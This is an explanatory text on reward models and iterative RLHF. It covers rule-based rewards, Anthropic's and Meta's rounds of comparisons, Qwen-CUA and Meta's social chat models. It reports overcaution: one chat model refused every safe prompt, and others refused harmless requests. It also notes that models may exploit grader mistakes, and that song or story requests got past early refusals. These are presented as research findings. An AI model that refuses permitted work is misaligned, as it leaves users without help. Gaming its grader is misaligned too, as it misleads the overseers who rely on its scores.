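In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues first tried the usual method of training a reward model on human ratings. Their simplified example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each type of request, it prescribed a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings, or full compliance. Annotators who had worked on similar prompts for months collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The chat model trained against the resulting reward model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, and its refusals also gave it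 a perfect safety score.

This happened because the researchers' labelling instructions called for diverse answers to each prompt but didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third did. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model scored a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to ruin the chat model.

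To fix this, the team replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe prompt in the data with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained. The second model no longer refused everything, although it still turned down about 15% of safe requests, including a question about the best way to steal a base in baseball.

The annotators' assumptions caused another fault. For prompts about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no help to users elsewhere. Fixing such a fault usually means relabelling existing data or collecting new data, and the team may discover it only after a full training run.

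### Propositions and weights

Mu and colleagues broke their policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgemental language" and "contains disallowed content". A language model, the grader, reads the conversation and a description of one proposition, then replies yes or no. The reward can use the probability the grader gives to "yes". The team chose this format because they found language models more accurate on small, specific questions than at rating an answer against a whole policy.

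People still had to check the grader, so the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and rewrote the grader's prompts until its ratings matched their labels well enough. The largest grader was right 94% of the time on average and the smallest only 44%. The largest recognised threatening language almost perfectly but was right only 83% of the time on whether an answer fully met the request.

The reward adds the weighted probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which the team had trained purely on helpfulness:

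total reward = preference score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the probability that a proposition is true and each w is its weight. The team also used the propositions to calculate probabilities for five broader classes of answer, such as "ideal", and included these in the sum. The sum had 18 to 23 terms, depending on the type of request.

To fit the weights, the team needed answers whose correct order it already knew. It had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, with faults on request. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as scolding, and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules then determined the order, so no person had to rank them. For every pair, the fitting procedure minimises

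loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher. The following invented example has two propositions and a user who asks for malicious code.

| Answer | Preference score | "Judgemental" | "Disallowed content" | Total with weights −1 and −2 | Total with weights −1.5 and −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
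| Plain refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.05 |
| Malicious code | 1.4 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

With the first pair of weights, the malicious code scores above the scolding refusal because the helpfulness model rates it so highly. These two answers give a loss of 1.2, which pushes the fitting towards heavier penalties. With the second pair of weights, the answers are ranked correctly and every gap is larger than one point, so the loss is zero. Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow's method had no such step to check that the combined reward ranked answers correctly. In the space example, fitting would have ruled out λ = 0.5.

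There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request were enough for a low error rate. A developer who changes the policy can therefore rewrite a proposition and have a new reward the same day, though the chat model has to go through reinforcement learning again before its behaviour changes. Fitted weights also caused fewer needless refusals than weights the team set by hand.

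### Fewer needless refusals, at a price

The team compared three large models. One was trained only for helpfulness, another also learned from the corrected human safety labels, and the third used the rule-based reward. For the human evaluation, researchers from the team judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. The automated evaluation used the grader on a larger set of prompts.

| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | Needless refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, automated | Needless refusals, automated |
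|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

Mu and colleagues summarise each model with an F1 score, which combines how often its answers are safe with how often it accepts safe requests. In the human evaluation, the rule-based model scored 97.1, the helpfulness-only model 95.8 and the one with human labels 91.7. The rule-based model's lead over the helpfulness-only model is barely larger than the statistical error. The rules show a clearer benefit on a public set of unsafe prompts from real users, where the grader found forbidden content in 31% of the helpfulness-only model's answers and 4% of the rule-based model's.

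The F1 score also treats the two faults as equally bad, which few developers would do. The model with human labels gave no unsafe answers in the human evaluation, so on these figures it is the better model if one unsafe answer is worse than about four and a half needless refusals. Another round of human data might also have removed most of its needless refusals, since the first correction had already cut them from 100% to 15%. The experiment shows that rules achieved a good balance with far less human labelling, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that human labels can't achieve the same balance.

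The automated figures need particular care because the same grader supplied the reward, so the chat model may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The team reduced this risk by testing on new prompts and leaving out the fitted weights. The human evaluation is a better safeguard, but it covered only about 350 prompts, and by the evaluators' count only 70 of them called for a refusal.

Several smaller experiments are more relevant to repairing a model. Adding the rules to the reward model that had learned from human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16%, so a team may be able to correct a faulty reward model without discarding it. However, a weak grader can cause the needless refusals that the rules are meant to prevent. On safe requests, the reward from the smallest grader ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one 33% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the largest, and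 chat models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. The default training also produced poorly worded replies to users who mentioned self-harm. When the team increased these prompts from about a quarter as many as the safe prompts to roughly as many, the wording improved and the other safety measures did not get worse.

### Rule-based rewards since 2024

OpenAI said in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* (2024) that it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it in later models. It didn't specify how much weight the rules carried in those products. It also warned that moving safety judgements from people to models could reduce human oversight and amplify the grading model's biases, and that rules work poorly for subjective tasks such as essay writing.

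*AutoRule* (2025) develops the method further by using a model to extract the rules from chains of reasoning. A grader then marks each rule as satisfied or not, and the reward is the share of rules satisfied plus the usual preference score, minus a KL penalty. This avoids fitting weights, but with 20 rules a single violation lowers the reward by only 0.05 points, however serious it is, and the preference score could easily outweigh that.

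*SafeGRPO* (2025) uses "rule" in a stricter sense, for models that handle both images and text. The model has to label the image, the text and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe, and explicit rules, rather than a learned preference model, check these labels. A wrong label for the combination cancels the reward for all the labels. The combined label matters because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together make a dangerous request.

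Rules also reflect choices about what a good refusal looks like, so a chat model trained on one set of rules can look faulty under another. Under the example policy that Mu and colleagues used in their experiments, an ideal refusal of a criminal request contained only a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards nearly the opposite. Its judge checks an answer against ten separate kinds of harm, and an unsafe answer gets −1. A safe answer gets 1.25 points, or 2.5 if it is also friendly, for instance because it offers a legal alternative.

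Some designs have the grader choose a level on a scale instead of answering yes or no. A scale can distinguish a slightly condescending answer from an insulting one, but it also gives the grader more ways to be wrong. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grader receives one rubric item at a time, with worked examples, and has to explain its evidence before choosing a level. Clinicians have written rubrics for ChatGPT's answers about health.

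People still need to check the graders. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a composite reward with separately weighted terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Its developers compared the grader's scores with human annotations and found that the two agreed much more closely when the grader was given written guidelines for judging both the model's reasoning and its final answer.

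## Repeated rounds of comparisons at Anthropic and in Llama 2

OpenAI added new judgements to its dataset after training its summarisers, and Sparrow's developers later did the same. Anthropic and then Meta began doing this every week, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the chat model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on.

### Why comparisons go stale

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the problem to the quality of the early answers. The initial model's answers mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model's training data contains few comparisons between good answers. For example, if half of the initial model's answers are muddled, raters' choices will mostly teach the reward model to prefer clear answers to muddled ones. After training, nearly all answers are clear, and the reward model has to distinguish a clear, correct answer from a clear answer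 with a mistake in it, though it was trained on few such pairs.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe two replies that Anthropic researchers wrote to a question about American presidential elections. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested Google. The other was long and fluent but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher. Their training data contained only text from models, so a falsehood carefully written by a person was probably unlike anything in it.

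The team also looked for the point at which training begins to exploit such weaknesses. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a chat model against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Both reward models had learned from the same crowdworkers, so this test would miss any mistake they shared.

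### Anthropic's weekly refresh

To remedy this, Bai and colleagues trained the best chat model they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models and new chat models on the combined data. They repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. They already had 44,000 from an initial model and 52,000 from a version that used best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 answers. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves raters less to choose between, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions at once.

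Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the older data, but it was also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison of two models with 52 billion parameters. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and the other on the same number, drawn equally from the initial model, the best-of-16 version and the weekly models. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data.

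This is good evidence that the kind of comparison matters as well as the number. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because a third of the mixed data came from best-of-16 answers, which require no reinforcement learning. A run without the weekly data would have shown how much each source contributed. Bai and colleagues also warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed and probably improved, so the later labels may also have been better.

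The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the initial model's answers, 70% of those between best-of-16 answers and 67% of those between the weekly models' answers. The researchers took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. Another possible reason is that fewer than a fifth of the comparisons came from the weekly models.

Collecting new data could not fix a problem with the task itself. To explore harmful behaviour, the team had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two answers. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data included few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Many of the project's earlier chat models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores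 were already near the top of the range in the comparisons, while their helpfulness scores could still improve. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They planned to fix it more fully later by asking crowdworkers for the best answer to a harmful request.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the open models of that name, describes 14 weekly batches with more than 1.4 million comparisons in all. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model and marked the better one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The batches grew as Meta added annotators and the existing ones became faster. The team asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

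| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set and trained reward models of several sizes as the data grew. Accuracy rose with more data and with larger models, and it hadn't levelled off by the last batch. The team took this as a reason to keep collecting comparisons, since a better reward model should produce a better chat model if nothing else changes. Meta later tracked reward-model accuracy across batches for its social chat models too.

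However, the comparisons became harder as the chat model improved, because the share of near ties, where two answers were of about equal quality, rose sharply. The final helpfulness reward model chose correctly in 80.7% of pairs with a significantly better answer but in 54.7% of near ties, which is little better than guessing. On a test set of only these two kinds of pair, its accuracy would be about 68% if they were equally common and about 60% if four in five were near ties. A team that tests its reward model only on the newest batch of comparisons could therefore see accuracy fall even though the model is as good as before.

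### Two reward models and a margin

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. Annotators also judged the two qualities in separate tasks with separate guidelines. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. Meta left out any comparison in which the annotator chose an unsafe answer over a safe one. This rule was sensible for a safety model, but it meant that the developers overruled some annotators.

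When reinforcement learning began, the team used only one of the two models' scores as the reward for each answer. It used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the safety model scored the answer below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This prevented high helpfulness from offsetting a low safety score, as it could in a weighted sum. On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the team had to rely on the tags on risky prompts to cover much of the rest.

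The team also used the annotators' strength of preference, which the standard loss ignores, by adding a margin m:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

In the larger of two sets of margins that Meta tested, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near tie. Suppose the chosen answer already scores two points above the rejected one. Without a margin or for a near tie, the loss is 0.13, and training has little left to correct. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

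The margin raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on near ties fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can cause problems because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta argued that the clearest pairs matter most for improving the chat model. That is probably true early on, but the growing share of near ties suggests that clear pairs become scarce as the model improves.

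### Five versions and the lost rhymes

Llama 2's chat model began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples. The team stopped there because, in a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as those written by annotators, and comparisons looked like a better use of the annotators' time. The team then trained five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling, and afterwards it added reinforcement learning.

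For each version up to V3, the Llama 2 team selected training answers only from the previous version's samples. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. People noticed this by reading the output, since the decline did not show in the average reward, which had risen.

The team attributed the loss to training V3 only on V2's samples. *Llama 2* compares it to forgetting in neural networks, where new training overwrites an old skill. The data seem at least as important here, because each new version started again from the base model, so V3 could keep V1's skills only if V2's samples still showed them. As an invented example, suppose a version writes a properly rhymed poem 20% of the time and the team samples ten answers to each prompt. At least one answer will rhyme for 89% of prompts, and a reward model that scores rhyme highly can select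 it. If the rate falls to 5%, only 40% of prompts will have a rhyming answer, and the next version will learn from unrhymed poems for the rest, so a small loss in one round can grow in the next.

From then on, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the training data. Meta reports that this fixed the rhyming and considerably improved overall performance, but gives no figures. It also says that the causes of such forgetting need further study. The improvement supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because older samples also add variety, which might have helped whatever the cause.

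In the same period, Meta also fixed a problem in which early versions stopped following standing instructions, such as to act as a public figure, after a few turns of conversation. The team attached the instruction to every user message, sampled the model's answers, and then removed the instruction from all messages except the first before training on the result. In a human evaluation of whether the model retained such details, the model without the fix scored 100% at the second turn, 10% at the fourth and zero at the sixth. With the fix, it scored 100% even at the twentieth. The test covered only public figures and hobbies, which also appeared in the training instructions, so it favoured the fixed model. In a few examples, the team also saw the model keep following a new kind of instruction, such as always answering in haiku.

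The safety work followed the same cycle. More than 350 people tried to provoke unsafe answers, and Meta used their conversations as training data. Asking for a song or a story, for instance, often got past an early model's refusals. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Each new candidate also gave safe answers to, on average, 90% of the prompts that had provoked unsafe ones before. The hourly rate is more convincing because the testers could try new attacks, whereas the old prompts may have been in the training data.

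Meta noticed that adding more safety data made the model respond more cautiously to harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

### How people rated the final model

The Llama 2 team compared candidates during development by their reward model scores first, and used human evaluation only for major versions. It checked for overoptimisation with a second, more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign of it. Annotators also compared the new model with the previous one as part of the next annotation batch, at no extra cost.

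For the final test, three annotators judged each pair of answers to more than 4,000 prompts. The largest Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023) 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. With that many prompts, the 95% interval for the 3.5-point lead is about 1 to 6 points. Both models had received a system prompt, a block of general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama 2's win rate rose to 44%, an increase of more than twice the original lead. Because the result was so sensitive to this change, Meta reasonably described the two models as on par.

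*Llama 2* lists further limitations of its human evaluation. The prompts covered only part of what users ask and included no coding or reasoning. Annotators judged only the last answer in a conversation. They agreed least when the two models were close in quality, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT were. On some factual questions that both models answered correctly, annotators preferred Llama 2 for its style, so those wins are weak evidence of how often it invents facts.

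The figures for progress between versions are weaker evidence than the final test because they came from Meta's own reward models and GPT-4. GPT-4 preferred the last version of Llama 2 to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human annotators, who compared responses to a different set of prompts, preferred it 53% of the time, excluding ties.

### What Llama 3 changed

Meta went through six rounds for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an extra step after each comparison, in which annotators could improve the answer they had chosen by editing it or telling the model what to fix. These edits showed which parts of the chosen answer were at fault. They also gave some prompts three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

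The team trained reward models on all the comparisons collected so far, but for direct preference optimisation it used mainly the latest batches, which came from the best recent models. The team also dropped pairs that annotators had marked only slightly or marginally better, whereas Meta had trained Llama 2's reward models on such pairs with a small margin or none. Dropping them makes the data cleaner, but if near ties became more common with each round, as they had for Llama 2, Meta was discarding a growing share of its annotators' work.

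Evaluation findings still guided the training data. The team wrote harder prompts for areas where the model lagged. It also noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the early data, so it removed or rewrote some examples and limited the share with phrases such as "I'm sorry".

A filter on Llama 3's training data caused a regression similar to Llama 2's loss of rhyming ability. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded coding answers for correctness and style, and the team kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of the hardest problems. The team then revised answers to those problems until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

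### The same cycle in a simulated world

Comparisons are awkward when a model acts instead of writing. Two five-minute recordings of an agent moving around a house may differ in so many ways that a rater can't say which is better. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore asked people to mark moments within a single recording when DeepMind's agent got closer to doing what a person had asked, or further from it. Raters made an average of 14 marks per recording.

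The reward model gives each moment a score U, which should rise between two moments if a rater marked progress and fall if the rater marked a mistake. The agent's reward for a step is the change in U, so the rewards for a whole recording add up to U at the end minus U at the start. An agent that picks up a cup and drops it again gets no net reward if U returns to its earlier value.

Abramson and colleagues tested repeated rounds on a single physical task, building a tower. They released an agent trained by imitation, collected 55,000 recordings of people asking it for various towers, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then released the new agent, collected another 66,000 recordings and retrained on both sets. Human judges rated each new agent above the one before, and the agent from the second round scored above human players. The researchers call this a proof of concept. In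 general, they found that the method helped less with answering questions than with following instructions. They also point out that reward models become outdated here too, so labelling has to continue as long as training does.

That is expensive, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model without people. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a chat model, then assumes that its new answers are better than its old ones and uses these pairs to update the reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for three rounds of ordinary DPO. But the assumption that new answers are better fails once overoptimisation sets in. The method drops pairs in which the reward model scores the old answer much higher, but it would keep a pair in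 which the reward model wrongly scores the new one higher.

### Qwen-CUA: failures choose the next data

By August 2026, developers could run much of the cycle with automatic checks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, describes a model that operates a computer from screenshots, using mouse and keyboard. After each round, the team looks for tasks the model still fails and kinds of software it handles poorly. Stronger "teacher" models demonstrate the failed tasks, people record new demonstrations, and the team collects more data on that software.

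It then trains a fresh model on the updated mixture. Every run of supervised fine-tuning starts from the same checkpoint, saved before this stage, so side effects of earlier runs can't build up in the model's weights, and improvements carry over only through the data. The risk, as Llama 2's development suggests, is that a skill dropped from the mixture won't carry over to the next model.

For reinforcement learning, the new model attempts each candidate task eight times, and the team keeps the tasks that it solves at least once but not every time. The reason lies in how the algorithm judges an attempt:

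advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The filter removes most very hard tasks. A task that the model solves half the time passes the filter 99% of the time, but a task that it solves 1% of the time passes only 8% of the time.

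The human signal in this process comes from demonstrations. Annotators carried out long pieces of work on desktops with realistic personal files and in specialised programs such as Blender. They didn't explain each step, so a model added the reasoning afterwards. A program sets the reward automatically by checking the state of the computer at the end of a task to measure whether, or how far, the model succeeded. The team built about 40,000 tasks with such checks. The published method uses no human comparisons and no reward model of human preferences, so it has the same form as the earlier cycles, but its findings come mostly from automatic tests.

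The model scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, compared with 73.3 for the general-purpose Qwen3.7. In the last round, reinforcement learning raised the score on a set of held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770, but the team also used that set to choose the best checkpoint, so the second figure is probably slightly too high. *Qwen-CUA* cautions against reading its progress chart as a controlled experiment, because the teachers, demonstrations and tasks all changed between rounds.

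Automatic checks can also teach a narrower skill than people want. When Abramson and colleagues trained agents on scripted rewards for six simple tasks, the agents did well on those tasks but poorly with people. Qwen-CUA's 40,000 tasks are far more varied and should transfer better. Even so, when the team tried the model in an internal browser extension, they found weaknesses that standard tests had missed, including in handling unfamiliar page layouts, recovering from failed actions and dealing with situations where the user needed to step in.

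## Meta's social chat models and live user tests

Meta judged Llama 2 mainly through paid annotators and its own reward models. For its later social chat models, it could also measure whether people used a new version more than the old one. These models play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, including characters that users create. Meta calls the development process CharacterFlywheel and published an account of it in March 2026. It began work in January 2024, launched the models publicly that July, and had completed fifteen versions by the spring of 2025.

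The models had to be engaging, and no program can check whether an in-character joke is funny as it can check whether a maths answer is correct. So the team relied on annotators' choices during development and on users' behaviour for the final test.

### One round of development

At the start of each round, the team sampled recent conversations from users and internal testers, filtered out unsafe material and identifying details, and balanced the sample across conversation types.

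Annotators judged answers in two settings. In static annotation, they read a fixed conversation and compared possible answers to its last message. In interactive annotation, they talked to the models themselves and chose between two answers at every turn. They mostly judged how engaging an answer was, but also marked answers that broke the character's instructions and rewrote some of them.

The team trained two kinds of reward model on these choices. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score, so it can rank any number of them. A pairwise model compares two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. Other models predicted user actions, such as continuing the conversation or giving a thumbs-up.

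In rejection sampling, the team kept the highest-scoring answer to a prompt only if it passed a threshold. This excluded prompts for which every answer was poor, so the team addressed the model's worst weaknesses later, in reinforcement learning. Meta ran only 70-billion-parameter models in the product, but it also trained 405-billion-parameter versions and used them to generate some of the candidate answers.

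The team used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 70B on the selected answers, safety examples, examples aimed at known faults and some of Llama 3.1's own training data. It then used a small amount of DPO to patch urgent safety and style problems. During reinforcement learning, the model received real conversations that stopped just before its turn, and the reward model scored only the next message, so the reward did not reflect how the conversation might have continued.

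Before release, the team ran standard benchmarks, compared reward-model scores, tracked habits such as preachiness, and tried to provoke unsafe answers. Annotators also talked to the new and old versions side by side. After each turn, the software randomly picked one of the two answers to continue the conversation, so that neither model gained an advantage by steering it.

The last step was an A/B test, a trial in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one. Each group usually received 10% of traffic, and Meta measured the results over seven days:

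breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged

depth = total engagement (such as messages sent) ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Meta reports the percentage difference between the two groups, called the lift. A lift in depth can mislead because depth leaves out people who sent nothing. Suppose that 400 people in the control group send 24 messages each and 100 send four, an average of 20. If a new model makes the 100 light users stop sending messages and changes nothing else, the average rises to 24, a 20% lift in depth, although nobody wrote more. Breadth would fall, so a gain in depth is convincing only if breadth does not fall.

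### How findings changed the data

The team revised the questions it asked annotators as new failures appeared. It kept these changes small so that labels from different months stayed compatible and the reward models could learn from all of them.

When people wrote in Hindi, the model often answered in English or added translations they hadn't asked for. The team built new fine-tuning and DPO examples from failures in live traffic. It also gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model, which favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. Without that correction, rejection sampling would probably have kept selecting English answers. On a hard test set, wrong-language answers fell from 75% to 1.5% and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

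Meta's broader measurements are less impressive. Between versions 13 and 15, the share of answers in the right language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi and from 45% to 87% for Hindi written in Latin letters, which still left about one answer in seven in the wrong language. A fix based on known failures can nearly eliminate errors on a test of similar cases and still leave many elsewhere.

The models also overused phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", and often produced broken formatting. The team wrote a program that removed or reduced these phrases and corrected the formatting in the fine-tuning data and in the conversations used as prompts for reinforcement learning. Repeated phrases fell by 60% in live traffic.

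Sometimes the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The team used answer length to find prompts that caused this, and added a penalty for long answers to the reward. It also excluded the marker that ends an answer from the DPO calculation. DPO normally lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including this marker, which may have taught the model not to stop. After these changes, such answers became 57.8% less common in live traffic. Meta doesn't report how much each change contributed.

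### Choosing which prompts to practise on

For reinforcement learning, the team wanted prompts that the model found difficult. Picking those with the lowest average reward selected about four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts, and longer conversations systematically received lower scores whether or not the answers were bad.

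The team switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. In this invented example, the model writes four answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long role-play | −2.1, −2.0, −2.0, −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.07 |
| Request for advice | −1.0, −0.5, 1.5, 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.27 |

Selecting by average would choose the role-play, where the reward model rates all four answers about equally good. Selecting by variance would choose the request for advice, where the chat model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, so training can reinforce the good answers.

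The choice matters even more with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Meta adapted for later versions. To calculate an answer's advantage, GRPO usually divides its distance from the group average by the group's spread, as in Qwen-CUA's training. The best role-play answer is only 0.1 above average but gets an advantage of 1.4, while the best advice answer is 1.5 above average and gets 1.2. Training on the role-play would strongly reinforce what may be noise. Variance is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a reward model that judges a topic unreliably can produce widely scattered scores too. Meta supports the change with this kind of reasoning and doesn't report an A/B test of it.

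The team tested whether the age of the prompts matters by training two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is a stronger result than most of those on repeated rounds, because the starting models were identical and the outcome was measured on users. It is consistent with the case for on-policy data. Each prompt includes messages that the chat model wrote earlier in the conversation, so old prompts train the new model to continue from messages it might no longer write.

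In another test, GRPO achieved 1.5% more breadth than online DPO, which learns from pairs of the current model's answers. According to Meta, this is because GRPO learns from the scores of all the answers generated for a prompt, which gives it more information.

### How well the reward models predicted people's choices

Meta trained a new reward model whenever it had a new batch of annotations, then tested each one on past and future batches. The table gives accuracy on static comparisons first, then on interactive ones.

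| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

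As the team added new batches, the reward models' accuracy on old ones stayed about the same, but the models were poor at predicting choices in later batches. On interactive comparisons from the following months, they did little or no better than chance. Meta attributes these especially weak results to the changing nature of live conversations.

The reward models may also have gone out of date as the chat model improved, the problem that led Anthropic to refresh its comparisons weekly. Either way, a higher reward model score for a new version is weak evidence that people will prefer it.

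In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each comparison in a set taken from user traffic. The team trained reward models on only the unanimous verdicts, on all verdicts, including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen verdict per comparison. It then tested each model on both randomly chosen verdicts and unanimous ones.

| Training labels | Pointwise, random verdicts | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, random verdicts | Pairwise, unanimous |
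|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All verdicts | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random verdict | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

With one verdict per comparison, the test showed almost no benefit from training. On unanimous verdicts, the pointwise models improved by about four points and the pairwise models by five to six. Training on conflicting labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones. OpenAI similarly found that removing low-confidence labels didn't help its summarisation reward model. Meta warns that its own finding may not hold for factual tasks, where disagreement often means that someone is wrong.

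A simple model explains why noisy labels hide progress. Suppose that an annotator picks the truly better answer with probability c, and a reward model does so with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If true accuracy a rises by one point, measured accuracy rises by 2c − 1 points. When annotators are right 70% of the time (c = 0.7), a real gain of four points appears as only 1.6. Three such annotators, judging independently, would be unanimous on 37% of comparisons and right on 93% of those. Measured on the unanimous comparisons alone, the same gain would appear as about 3.4 points.

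Unanimous labels require three verdicts per comparison, though. In this model, a team with a fixed number of verdicts would detect an improvement more reliably by collecting single verdicts on three times as many comparisons. Triple annotation makes more sense when suitable conversations are scarce, or when neither response is better in many of the pairs, which is likely with something as subjective as engagement.

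### The twelfth version

The reward models' weakness had practical consequences in November 2024. Meta recorded two win rates for each new version against the previous one, one from a reward model trained on user traffic and the other from a reward model trained on internal traffic. The table shows both win rates alongside the A/B results, with approximate 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
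|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
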